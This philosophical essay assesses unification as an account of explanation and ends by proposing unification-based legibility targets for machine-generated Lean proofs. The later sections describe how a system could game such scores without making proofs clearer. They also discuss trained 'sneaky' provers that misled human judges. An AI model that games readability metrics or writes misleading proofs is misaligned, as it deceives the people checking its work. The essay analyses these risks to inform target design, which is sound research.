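Brumfiel's complaint is also partly about unity. Hafner and Mancosu say that he wanted proofs with a "natural" uniformity. Transfer uses the same method for every theorem, but it handles the real numbers by one argument and every other field by comparison with them. Brumfiel's proofs work the same way in all fields, though each theorem may need a new idea. A unificationist could side with Brumfiel by giving more weight to uniformity across fields, but Kitcher's three factors don't determine which kind of uniformity matters more.

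### How far experts agree

Other mathematical cases fit unification better. The philosopher Marc Lange, whose examples the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, takes the number keys of a calculator:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

When the digits 1 to 9 are arranged in order in a 3 × 3 grid, reading any row, column or main diagonal in either direction and then repeating its digits backwards gives sixteen numbers, such as 123321 and 159951. All of them are divisible by 37. Checking them one by one proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. The three digits always have the form *a*, *a* + *d*, *a* + 2*d*, so the six-digit number is 111,111*a* + 12,210*d*, which equals 37 × (3,003*a* + 330*d*). Nearly everyone would call this single argument a better explanation than the sixteen separate checks. Counting patterns or counting bits would also favour it.

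Single cases like these can't show how often unity and explanation go together. *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, an earlier paper by Hafner and Mancosu, adds that some mathematical explanations are not proofs, and argues that the variety of explanations is a problem for Kitcher's account. For example, mathematicians sometimes explain results by recasting a whole subject in new concepts. A score might rise because of the shorter proofs that follow, but those proofs are a by-product of the explanation.

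Experts also have to agree before anyone can test a score against their judgement. In *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs* (2021), Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same proposition. The mathematicians agreed remarkably well about which proofs explained more, although their rankings conflicted with some claims philosophers had made about which kinds of proof explain. The agreement is encouraging for Friedman, who hoped for a standard of intelligibility that was constant across a large class of people. But mathematicians share a training, and a study of 38 of them ranking proofs of one proposition can't show that experts in a field with rival schools would also agree.

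Experts in different periods have disagreed about what is explanatory. In 1734 the Jesuit Louis Castel granted that Newton had mathematically connected the inverse-square law with the planets' elliptical orbits, but denied that one was the reason for the other, because Newton had given no mechanism. The historian Yves Gingras, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that more and more people came to accept the mathematics as an explanation over the eighteenth century. Castel and these later readers were judging the same derivation, so a structural score can't match both verdicts.

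It is also unclear what the experts are grading. Wagner (2025) argues that there is no easy way to say when two texts contain the same proof, and that judgements of a proof's explanatory value depend on more than the proof itself. If so, experts may give a proof a high mark partly for its connections with other proofs they know. This would suit a unificationist, who also looks beyond the single proof, but the marks would then depend partly on which connections those experts have in mind.

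### Explanations that make knowledge less unified

If understanding consists in unity, a new explanation should make the whole body of knowledge more unified. Schurz explicitly requires this, holding that an argument gives someone understanding only if adding it makes that person's beliefs more unified. Gijsbers disagrees and thinks some good explanations make knowledge less unified.

In Schurz's example, your colleague Peter falls past your third-floor window. Hearing that he was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier would not help you understand why, because that is just as puzzling. But it would help to hear that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet, because, according to Schurz, the test needs less explaining than the fall does.

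Gijsbers replies that a premise must be at least nearly as surprising as whatever it makes likely. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand of a test today, and that a test would give Peter a 90% chance of falling past your window. Then the chance of the fall was at least 0.9 in a thousand, so the fall was hardly more surprising than the test. Schurz measures the need for explanation by whether there is a plausible story of how the event could have come about, not by probability. Gijsbers answers that any such story about the test also supplies one about the fall. On Gijsbers's view, people stop asking questions because they lose interest, not because their beliefs have reached some level of unity.

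This reply is effective against the idea that explanations account for surprising facts by citing unsurprising ones. It is less effective against unification, because a premise can be as surprising as the fall and still connect the fall with other things, such as the fire engine in the car park.

Gijsbers's stronger example is Max Planck's 1900 derivation of the spectrum of light that hot bodies give off, which assumed that energy comes in fixed portions. Gijsbers treats this as an assumption about light itself, though historians usually credit that step to Einstein in 1905. Both versions conflicted with established physics, and light quanta in particular broke many of the connections that physicists had built on the wave theory. At first, Planck did not believe in light quanta, and almost no one else did either. Gijsbers argues that if Planck had believed in them, he would have had a perfectly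 good explanation of the spectrum, even though physics would have become less unified.

The damage was temporary. Within a few years Einstein had used quanta to account for the photoelectric effect and for the way solids hold less heat at low temperatures, and quantum theory went on to unify far more than it had disrupted. A unificationist can point to this, but it would be odd if physicists had begun to understand the spectrum of hot bodies only when someone found a use for quanta elsewhere. It seems more natural to say that they understood the spectrum better and the rest of physics worse. Gijsbers describes a web of statements joined by arguments, where explaining a fact may require connecting that fact better to other statements but doesn't require the whole web to become better connected. A single score for the whole web would have gone down just when one part of it became clearer.

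Gijsbers thinks unification seems so important because people accept an explanation only if they believe its premises, and premises that fit with everything else are easier to believe. On this account unification measures believability, and if it measures nothing else, it is of little use for results that a proof checker has already certified.

Schurz has since relaxed his position and treats explanation as a prototype concept, with typical virtues that include unification, causality and giving grounds to expect what happened. None is necessary or sufficient, just as flying is typical of birds although penguins don't fly. On this view, Planck's explanation is atypical rather than a counterexample. *Unificatory Understanding and Explanatory Proofs*, a 2021 paper about mathematics, similarly treats unification as giving one type of understanding. These positions are easier to defend than Friedman's,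 but they allow a proof with a low score to be perfectly intelligible for some other reason.

### The mattress and the rug

Knowles (2021), in *Unification and mathematical explanation*, asks whether mathematical explanations of physical facts get better as they unify more. For example, a mattress sags unevenly unless its owner keeps changing its position. A rectangular mattress has four positions, since either face can be up and either end can be at the head. If the owner always makes the same move, the mattress never occupies more than two of them, so it still sags unevenly. A move that keeps the same face up leaves the other face unused, and a move that turns the mattress over returns it to its starting position when made twice. In mathematical terms, the group of symmetries of a rectangle is not *cyclic*, which means that no single symmetry produces all the others by repetition.

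The same fact about symmetries explains why a rectangular rug fades unevenly in the sun if its owner always turns it the same way. Worn springs and faded dyes have almost nothing physical in common, so explaining both is an impressive unification. But Knowles imagines a world with different laws, where light doesn't fade dyes. There the fact has less unifying power, because it explains one fewer thing, but it explains the sagging mattress just as well.

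Knowles also describes a case where explanatory power increases but unifying power does not. Hexagonal mattresses sag unevenly under the same routine, and so do mattresses in the shape of any other regular polygon. None of their symmetry groups is cyclic, because each contains both rotations, which keep the same face up, and reflections, which turn the mattress over. Repeating a rotation never turns the mattress over, and repeating a reflection only returns it to its starting position. This explains the sagging more deeply than saying only that the group is not cyclic, but both explanations cover the same mattresses.

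A unificationist could object that this counts only the mattresses, and that we should also count the facts about symmetry groups. There used to be a separate fact for each shape, and now they all follow from one. Knowles answers that this explains a general truth about polygons, whereas the original question was about one mattress. That is a fair point about grading explanations one at a time, which is how philosophers usually discuss them, but it is less damaging to a score for a whole body of results.

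The rug argument has the same limit. It shows that the rug's existence doesn't improve the explanation of the mattress, but not that someone who sees what the two have in common understands no more than someone who knows about each separately. Weber and Lefevere argue in *Unification, the answer to resemblance questions* that scientists do ask why different things are alike, and that answering such questions properly requires unification. "Why do my mattress and my rug both wear unevenly?" is one such question. Knowles concedes that seeing such connections is valuable and helps people find better explanations.

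Knowles's most general argument is about how people judge explanations. A parent can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. A train takes an hour to travel 10 kilometres at 10 kilometres per hour because 10 divided by 10 is 1. Most people would say that the arithmetic explains the parent's failure but only helps calculate the train's arrival time. They can say this at once, without knowing how widely either piece of arithmetic applies.

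This is a problem for the philosopher Sam Baron, who adapted Kitcher's patterns to mathematical explanations in 2020. On Baron's theory, a mathematical fact explains a physical one only if the same pattern of argument works in areas with different physical laws, and no purely physical pattern unifies as much. Knowles points out that nobody checks either condition before deciding that the strawberries are a case of explanation. Even if Baron's theory sorted every example correctly, it wouldn't explain how people tell which ones are explanations.

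A score could still agree with people's judgements if unification usually went along with something they notice. Knowles considers whether generality could be that feature. People can see that an argument doesn't depend on springs or dyes, but this shows only that it *could* apply elsewhere. Knowles's few invented cases can't settle the factual question of whether arguments that look general usually unify a lot.

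### What explaining does to learners

In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, the psychologists Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo (2010) studied what people look for when they try to explain something. They took their hypothesis from philosophical theories of explanation as unification. Participants studied pictures of eight robots, each labelled "glorp" or "drent". Body shape was easy to notice and correctly predicted the label for six of the eight. The feet came in many shapes, but every glorp had pointed feet and every drent had flat ones, so this subtler rule fitted all eight.

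Some participants had to explain why each robot might belong to its category. Those in the comparison groups described the robots, thought aloud or studied however they liked, depending on the experiment. In all three experiments, the people who explained were more likely to find the rule about feet. The people who described the robots remembered more details about them.

These experiments are good evidence that trying to explain things makes people search for broad patterns. They don't show that a broader pattern gives more understanding, because Williams and Lombrozo had designed the robots so that the broadest rule was also the correct one. In a follow-up, *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder ran two experiments in which participants learned to classify artefacts or people, and the obvious pattern had exceptions. Explaining made participants learn less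 well, because they overgeneralized the pattern. Searching for broad patterns therefore helped or harmed learning depending on how unified the material was.

Elizabeth Kon and Tania Lombrozo (2017) found, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, that explaining led people towards a subtle rule without exceptions even when they could predict every case without it. Another rule had exceptions, but these shared a feature, so a learner could predict them with a second rule. This suggests that people don't dislike exceptions only because exceptions lead to wrong predictions. A score based on description length would also rank the subtler rule higher, as long as it took fewer bits to state than the other two rules together.

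M. Pacer and Tania Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, came closest to testing Friedman's idea. They compared counting all the causes in an explanation with counting only those it leaves unexplained. For example, a doctor might attribute a patient's two symptoms to two unrelated diseases, or to one disease that caused the other. Both diagnoses mention two diseases, but the first leaves both unexplained, while the second leaves only one. In four experiments, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total number.

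That is very close to Friedman's view that people want as few brute facts as possible. But the preference also misled people. It persisted to some extent even when the evidence made the more complicated explanation more likely, and people who chose a simpler but less likely explanation then misremembered what they had observed. So Friedman seems to be right about what people like, but liking an explanation is weak evidence of understanding.

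To test whether unity helps people understand, an experimenter can keep the material the same and vary whether people know what unites it. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson did this in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972). They read people a passage about washing clothes that never mentioned clothes and gave only vague instructions, such as sorting things into groups and not doing too many at once. People who heard the topic beforehand later recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas, compared with 2.8 for people who never heard it. They also rated the passage as about twice as comprehensible. People who heard the topic only after the passage recalled 2.7 ideas, no more than those who never heard it.

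This is better evidence for unificationists than the robots are, since knowing what tied the sentences together made people understand and remember them better. But it counts against a score that leaves out the reader. Everyone heard the same sentences, with the same relations between them, so any score computed from the passage would be the same for all three groups, even though their understanding differed. Knowing the topic also helped only because everyone was already familiar with laundry, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unity from that of familiarity.

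None of these experiments compared materials with different unification scores. A direct test would give people two equally long and equally unfamiliar sets of derivations of the same results, one using few patterns and one using many, and then measure how well they solved new problems. Without such a test, the evidence that people seek unity is much stronger than the evidence that a more unified set of results is easier to understand.

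### Having a theory and being able to use it

People can also know a unified theory without seeing its unity. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle that solved them, such as the conservation of energy, and a count of argument patterns describes physics as they see it. The samples were small, but the difference is the one Kuhn noticed in students who know the equations but can't do the exercises.

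Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks made skill part of the definition of intelligibility in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005). On their view, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Someone who could only put numbers into the equations might get the same answer, but the theory would not be intelligible to that person.

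De Regt and Dieks regard unification as one of several tools for making theories intelligible, along with causal reasoning and visualization. Which tools work depends on the scientists' training and on the theory. In *From Explanation to Understanding*, Filatov calls this kind of view pragmatic because it ties understanding to the cognitive skills of a scientist or group of scientists. Hempel used the same word for everything he wanted to exclude from the theory of explanation.

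Anyone can check whether a physicist can predict what the pressure will do, so skill is not a matter of taste. But intelligibility in this sense varies from person to person far more than Friedman wanted. No calculation over laws and derivations could determine it, because the laws of thermodynamics are equally unified whether a chemist or a lawyer is reading them.

One weakness of the definition is that someone might develop a good feel for a theory's consequences through long practice, without grasping why they follow. An experienced user of a program can often tell what it will do without knowing anything about the code. Still, a unificationist has to address the case of a person who holds the unified theory but can't use it.

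### A small set of incomprehensible axioms

Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, argues that unificationists can't say anything useful about someone who can derive everything from a few basic principles but doesn't understand the principles themselves. They assume that a smaller set of basic beliefs is easier to understand, which Shaffer calls a dogma.

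Shaffer gives three examples. A community might trace all phenomena to a few inscrutable supernatural causes. Physicists might derive both general relativity and quantum mechanics from string theory, whose concepts are arguably harder than those of either theory. And anyone can derive every accepted statement from a few axioms that contradict each other, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

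The contradictory axioms are not a counterexample to Kitcher's account, because he requires the corpus to be consistent and every premise to belong to it. He could also exclude the supernatural causes if the community's pattern were loose enough to explain anything, although Shaffer replies that one can imagine stricter patterns whose terms nobody understands. String theory is the best example because it has none of these defects. If it succeeded, physics would have fewer basic assumptions, but most physicists would probably find them harder to work with than the ones they replaced. Counting either patterns or assumptions would favour such a theory, however hard they are to learn.

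Shaffer concludes that there are two kinds of understanding: *reductive* understanding, which comes from deriving many things from few, and *semantic* understanding, which means grasping what the basic terms mean. Shaffer thinks scientific understanding requires both, and that each comes in degrees. This seems right, and it explains why unification can look sufficient in the standard examples. Everyone who discusses Newton's laws already knows roughly what "mass" and "force" mean, so they have semantic understanding without anyone mentioning it. They would lack it if a machine introduced thousands of definitions of its own.

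Friedman could repeat his reply to Scriven that nobody needs to understand the basic laws to explain other things by them, but that reply was about laws that have no further explanation. A physicist can know exactly what a law of quantum mechanics implies without knowing why it holds. Someone who doesn't know what the law means can't even follow the derivations.

Shaffer also objects that nobody could make the comparisons that unificationists require. Before choosing the simplest system of beliefs, people would have to check that each candidate was consistent. One hundred independent yes-or-no statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Shaffer infers that if explanation required such comparisons, nobody could explain anything. This conclusion is too strong, because programs often settle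 such questions without trying every combination, and Kitcher only asked scientists to compare the few proposals they have. A derivation could also belong to the best system without anyone having shown that it does, although people would then be unable to know how much they understood.

### Bangu's local understanding

Bangu (2016), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, accepts part of the criticism and tries to save unificationism by changing it. He thinks Friedman and Kitcher's interest in understanding the world as a whole impoverished their notion of understanding. People who ask why gases expand want to understand gases, and are disappointed to hear that the total number of mysteries has gone down. A good theory should provide this *local* understanding as well as the global kind.

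Bangu argues that the best unifications already provide it, because they improve the description of each thing they unify. According to Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period *p* divided by the cube of its average distance *A* from the sun is the same for every planet:

*p*²/*A*³ = constant.

What physicists derive from Newton's theory is more informative:

*p*²/*A*³ = 4π²/(*GM*),

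where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the sun. The number that Kepler could only measure now has an explanation. It also tells us what to expect elsewhere. The sun has about 1,047 times the mass of Jupiter, so the same ratio should be about 1,047 times as large for Jupiter's moons, and it is. Newton's theory even corrects Kepler slightly. Strictly speaking, *M* should include the planet's own mass, which makes the ratio for Jupiter about a tenth of a percent smaller than it would otherwise be.

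The kinetic theory improves the gas law in the same way. Physicists already knew that *PV*/*T* was constant for a given sample of gas. From the theory they can derive that the constant is *Nk*, the number of molecules multiplied by Boltzmann's constant. They learn something new about the gas itself, as well as learning that it obeys Newton's laws as the planets do.

Bangu therefore wants to replace unification in general with *ontologically reductive* unification, which shows that apparently different things are fundamentally the same kind of thing. The unified account then includes causal explanations, and Bangu hopes that one theory can cover what Salmon divided between two. This improves on Friedman's count because it explains why deriving Kepler's law from Newton's does more than remove an item from a list. It also gives a reason to discount the Rotary list, which doesn't show that bald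 members have anything deeper in common.

The drawback is that such unifications are rare. Bangu calls them epochal achievements, and Knowles objects that hardly any ordinary application of mathematics would qualify. The divisibility of the sixteen calculator numbers by 37 has a good explanation, but finding it didn't require discovering a new kind of thing. Someone who scored a library of proofs this way would get almost the same result for every entry. They would also have to decide which things reduce to which, and they couldn't do that by counting derivations.

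Bangu also sets aside the complication that an explanation gives understanding only if somebody grasps it, on the grounds that understanding is objective and the feeling of understanding is not. Rozenblit and Keil's zippers are a good reason to distrust the feeling, but being able to use an explanation is not a feeling. Given the orbits of Jupiter's moons and the formula for *p*²/*A*³, some people can work out Jupiter's mass and others can't, although they all have the same derivation in front of them.

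## Using unification as a target for machine-generated results

An imperfect measure of understanding may still be useful if proofs usually become easier to follow when a system rewrites them to score higher. A *legibility target* is a quantity that a system is built or trained to raise in order to make proofs easier to follow. A score used this way has to meet a higher standard than one that is only compared with experts' judgements, because a system that searches for high scores will also find ways to raise them without making the proofs clearer.

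### Why leave the reader out of a target

The obvious target is a model of a reader. Someone could train a model on mathematicians' ratings of proofs, then reward a system for writing proofs the model rates highly. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons to be cautious about AI designs that use human models. They use the term for models of people's preferences and for models that imitate other aspects of how people think or behave.

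One of their concerns is that people's judgment stops being an independent check on a system's results when the system is trained to please them. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city and the planners like it. If the system has no model of what planners like, their approval is decent evidence that the network would work. But if its builders trained it to produce designs that planners like, the planners would probably approve of a bad design too. Similarly, a panel of mathematicians can learn something new by reading proofs from a system that has only been trained to raise a structural score, but they learn much less if the system was trained on a model of the panel.

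Another reason to avoid human models is that a system that has learned little about people is less likely to find ways to manipulate them. The main counterargument is that people can hardly oversee a system's reasoning without the system learning something about them, so avoiding human models means giving up a useful safeguard.

Manipulation matters less for proofs in Lean, since the proof checker establishes the theorem however persuasive the text is. The argument about independent checks still applies, because people overrate how well they understand things like zippers, and a system trained on their ratings of their own understanding could learn to write proofs that produce the same false sense of understanding.

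### What people changed in the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians and computer scientists already do by hand what a legibility target is supposed to automate. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. It shows how to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers' statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

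On the day the paper was posted, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, accompanied by a Lean proof, of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson, who had only begun to understand the proofs, noted that both seemed to use some kind of compression and then finish with diagonalization, a very old method. He wrote that there was probably also an explanation of how the arguments get around a known barrier, but that he couldn't give it yet. Kitcher would have recognized this as the start of understanding, because Aaronson began by identifying the patterns the arguments follow.

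Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, describe in more detail what people changed. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers sum to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*², and decades of work had barely improved on it. The textbook methods for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP) take time proportional to *n*³. Many other results rested on the hypothesis that nobody could lower either exponent. Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that lowers both, in a session with 16 million tokens of output and no human input. The published exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

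The core of the algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. A known method computes every entry by splitting the problem into a tree of smaller multiplications. The new algorithm visits only the branches required for the selected entries, and most of the analysis is devoted to showing that the entries share enough branches for this to save time. *Reductions*, which are methods for turning one problem into another, then extend the improvement to 3SUM, APSP and many other problems.

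Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the core of the algorithm but changed a good deal around it:

- They presented it differently and with other numerical parameters, some of which they chose for simplicity.
- Claude had supplied its own reduction to the core problem. They left it out and used reductions that researchers already knew, which "suffice and strengthen the connection" with earlier work.
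- They avoided the language of tensors, in which specialists usually describe such algorithms. Some readers don't know it, and it tends to hide the features that make this algorithm work.
- They explained the older methods from the beginning.
- They left out more complicated versions with slightly better exponents.

They also added new results, including a version that answers questions about single entries as they arrive.

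A structural score would reward only some of this. Replacing a new reduction with known ones is unification in almost exactly Kitcher's sense, because the proof then relies on patterns that the field already uses. But explaining old methods from the beginning makes a paper longer and adds nothing to the corpus, so a score would ignore or penalize it. Avoiding tensors may also add bits if the library already contains the relevant definitions.

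Leaving out the better exponents is a different kind of change, because it weakens the theorem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes people making the same trade-off after OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs in which they aimed for simplicity instead of the best bounds. Any bound that grows slowly enough refutes the hypothesis, so they didn't need the best one.

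The unit-distance problem provides a more extreme example. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*, but an OpenAI model found arrangements with about *n*^(1+ε) pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a group of mathematicians wrote a simplified proof that gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, then improved every step and raised ε to 0.014114. Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's write-up and longer than the simplified proof.

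A target that requires the theorem to stay exactly the same rules out one of the most common ways people simplified these proofs. If the theorem may change, somebody has to decide how much ε to give up for each page saved. An ε of 6 × 10⁻³⁸ is enough for someone who only wants to know whether Erdős was right, but not for someone who wants the true rate of growth. That decision depends on what people were asking, which a computer can't work out from the proofs.

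### Specifying the target

A usable target needs a corpus, a language, a scoring rule and a limit on length.

The natural choice of corpus is a formal library such as mathlib, fixed at one version. The system can use anything in the library without penalty but is penalized for every definition and lemma it adds. Whoever sets the target must also list in advance the theorems that count as results. Formal proofs are convenient because a computer can extract which statements depend on which, even at a very large scale. Anthropic describes a proof by Claude with 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, where each theorem is a node in a shared dependency graph. About 2.5 million of those lines are automatically generated boilerplate, so excluding them reduces the length by almost a fifth.

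One could score the Lean text as written or the fully detailed proof that Lean checks. The written text can hide any amount of work behind a command that searches for a proof, while the detailed version is full of bookkeeping that nobody reads. A reasonable compromise is to expand the automated commands but keep the named lemmas and definitions. It would also help to standardize names and layout, because otherwise the system will save bits by shortening names.

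**Scoring rule.** Let *B* be the library, *T* the proofs of the listed theorems, and *P* the new definitions and lemmas, together with the lemmas' proofs. The system should minimize

*L*(*P* | *B*) + *L*(*T* | *B*, *P*),

where *L*(*X* | *Y*) is the number of bits needed to write out *X* when *Y* is already available. This is minimum description length with the library as background.

Without a limit on length, the best description may be a short program that searches for the proofs. One could cap the total number of steps, or cap the steps in each lemma's proof and leave the total unlimited. The cap on each lemma is closer to how mathematicians handle long proofs, since they break them into pieces of manageable size. But what size is manageable depends on the reader, and copying the typical length of a proof in mathlib would only copy what suited its contributors.

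The limit is therefore a very simple model of the reader. It may be better to publish the score for several limits than to choose one. This makes the score's dependence on readers explicit, because the limit is a number that anyone can change.

### Fourteen patterns or one

An invented example shows how the scores can conflict. Suppose Lean has checked two proofs of the same theorem. The *mixed proof* uses 14 patterns, such as induction and a counting argument, and takes 200 steps. The *rewriting proof* uses a single pattern, replacing part of an expression with something equal to it. It uses 16 equations and takes 100,000 steps.

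The rewriting proof is better by pattern count, since it uses 1 pattern and the mixed proof uses 14. Counting this way requires adapting Kitcher's definitions. His patterns fix the number of lines in a derivation, so we have to treat each step as a separate derivation. The rewriting proof then derives 100,000 intermediate statements, and the mixed proof only 200. Counting those as results would reward the rewriting proof for its length, so only the theorem itself should count.

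The mixed proof does better on stringency, because the rewriting pattern allows any of 16 equations to be applied at any place in any expression, while each pattern in the mixed proof presumably allows much less. Kitcher's principle C therefore does not rank the two proofs, since the rewriting proof has fewer patterns and the mixed proof has stricter ones.

To compare description lengths, suppose each of the 14 patterns takes 150 bits to state, and each step of the mixed proof takes 30 bits, including the choice of pattern. The mixed proof then takes 2,100 + 6,000 = 8,100 bits. For the rewriting proof, the pattern and its equations take 900 bits. Each rewriting step takes 4 bits to choose an equation and 10 bits to choose one of 1,024 places, so the 100,000 steps take 1,400,000 bits. The mixed proof's description is therefore about 173 times shorter.

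Now suppose that the rewriting always uses the first equation on the list that applies, at the leftmost place where it applies. A description of the proof then no longer has to specify each step. If the rule takes 200 bits to state, the description of the rewriting proof shrinks to 1,100 bits, although the proof still has 100,000 steps.

| | Mixed proof | Rewriting proof |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 14 | 1 |
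| Steps | 200 | 100,000 |
| Stringency of the patterns | higher | lower |
| Bits, if every step is specified | 8,100 | 1,400,900 |
| Bits, if a rule fixes the rewriting steps | 8,100 | 1,100 |

A cap of 1,000 steps would exclude the rewriting proof. A penalty for each step is more gradual. At *c* bits per step, the totals are 8,100 + 200*c* for the mixed proof and 1,100 + 100,000*c* for the rewriting proof, which are equal when *c* is about 0.07. Any higher penalty favours the mixed proof. If the same two methods prove 1,000 similar theorems of the same length, the threshold falls only slightly, to about 0.06, because the bits for the 14 patterns are then spread across all the mixed proofs.

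Most mathematicians would presumably rather read 200 steps than 100,000, but they don't always want to read the steps. Nobody feels they have missed an insight because a computer multiplied two large numbers. If the 100,000 rewritings are routine algebra at the end of a clear argument, people may be glad to skip them. If they are the whole argument, they hide the reason the theorem is true, much as Brumfiel's mechanical procedure did. The measure gives each step the same weight in both cases.

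### How a system could raise the score without making anything clearer

A system rewarded for using few patterns could number the 14 patterns in the mixed proof and define a single new one, "apply pattern *k*", with *k* running from 1 to 14. The pattern count would fall from 14 to 1, but the proof would be no easier to read, and perhaps slightly harder. A reward based on pattern count would therefore need a version of Kitcher's ban on artificial predicates that a computer can apply. Counting bits instead prevents this trick, as it did with the pattern that joined peas and falling stones.

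Counting bits has its own weakness, because the count leaves out everything already in the library. If the system may add to the library, it can add thousands of special-purpose lemmas while proving one theorem and use them in the next proof without their adding to the count. If all 29,511 theorems in Claude's proof went into the reference library, any later proof that used them would look short, whether or not anyone had read them. One remedy is to freeze the library. Another is to score the library and the new results together, though a large library makes each new result a tiny part of the total.

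Catch-all methods are harder to exclude. A system can write a program that settles a whole class of statements, prove once that the program is correct, and then run it on one case after another. Each written proof would be only a line or two long. A penalty per step helps only if it counts the work the computer does when it runs the program, as well as the lines in the proof. Lean already keeps a rough count of this work, in units called heartbeats. But a high penalty on computation also discourages good uses of it, and may push the system to write out long proofs of things that people would be happy to leave to computation.

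A score computed against mathlib rewards proofs that use the definitions chosen by the people who wrote it. This is probably the main reason to expect the target to work, since mathematicians tend to name the things they find useful to think with. It also makes the score depend partly on its audience, because mathlib contains thousands of human decisions about which concepts deserve a name. If a proof needs a really new concept, the full definition of that concept counts against it. Mathematicians can still audit the results fairly independently, because the target contains no model of anyone's approval.

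The 3SUM result shows how much the choice of corpus can matter. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call it a success for their field because a web of reductions turned one algorithm into faster algorithms for a great many problems. Researchers had built that web over decades, mostly to argue that the problems were hard. The algorithm unifies a great deal when measured against a corpus that contains the reductions, but without them it does little more than compute some entries in a product of thin tables.

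A machine-written library would remove the contributors' preferences, but people may find its vocabulary useless. A sensible check is to score the same proofs against both a human-written library and a machine-written one. If the ranking reverses, it probably reflects the vocabulary more than the arguments.

### Systems that already shorten or restructure proofs

Nobody seems to have trained a system on a full unification score, but several research groups have worked on parts of one. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) presents a language model trained to shorten Lean proofs. The model learns from its own successful simplifications, and a separate program cleans up its code. In use, it shortens a proof repeatedly. It cut the length of proofs by an average of 87% on MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and by 57% on the harder PutnamBench. It also cut another system's proofs of problems from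 the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 49%.

These large reductions suggest that machine-written proofs contain a lot of waste. *ProofOptimizer* anticipates proofs that are "concise and readable", but the percentages measure only concision. A proof can shrink because the model found a better idea or because one automated command replaced fifty explicit lines, and the proof's length doesn't distinguish between the two.

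*Proof-Refactor* (2026) comes closer to unification. It reorganizes machine-written proofs around helper lemmas that other proofs could reuse, rather than aiming directly for the shortest text. Compared with a baseline method, it raised an average quality score by 0.31 on Putnam2025, a set of competition problems, and by 0.45 on PutnamBench. The human readability component of that score rose from 3.99 to 4.26 on one set and from 3.67 to 4.18 on the other. The share of words that *Proof-Refactor* removed was 2.5 percentage points higher than the baseline's on PutnamBench but 3.8 points lower on Putnam2025.

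The Putnam2025 result is interesting because quality went up even though the proofs shrank less. This fits Aryal's finding that most intermediate claims in mathlib save no space. A target that rewards reusable structure therefore seems better than one that rewards brevity alone. But a gain of a quarter or half a point in a readability score does not yet show that anyone can do more with the proof.

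The most careful test with people was about something slightly different. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) evaluates a method for translating the proofs in Euclid's *Elements* into Lean while keeping Euclid's steps. Fourteen researchers and students who knew Lean and geometry, none of them on the research team, compared formal versions of 30 of the 48 propositions in Book I. They saw Euclid's proof with two formal versions, which were in random order and had clues to the method removed, and they could inspect the state of each proof line by line. In 381 pairwise judgements, they favoured the new method over an earlier one on every dimension.

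The reviewers judged whether the Lean proof follows Euclid's, a criterion that can't be applied to a machine-found proof with no human original. But unification scores still need to be tested, and a similar blind design would suit that test. Reviewers would try to adapt a high-scoring and a low-scoring proof of the same theorem to a slightly different theorem.

### Targets that use a reader

The best-known reader-based target comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a language model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover was sometimes "helpful", rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes "sneaky", rewarded for wrong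 ones that did.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions. Structural scores lack this kind of evidence. However, the same people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so training with a small verifier also made the prover better at misleading people. This seems to justify Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about human models, although the researchers produced the sneaky solutions on purpose, to make the verifier harder to fool.

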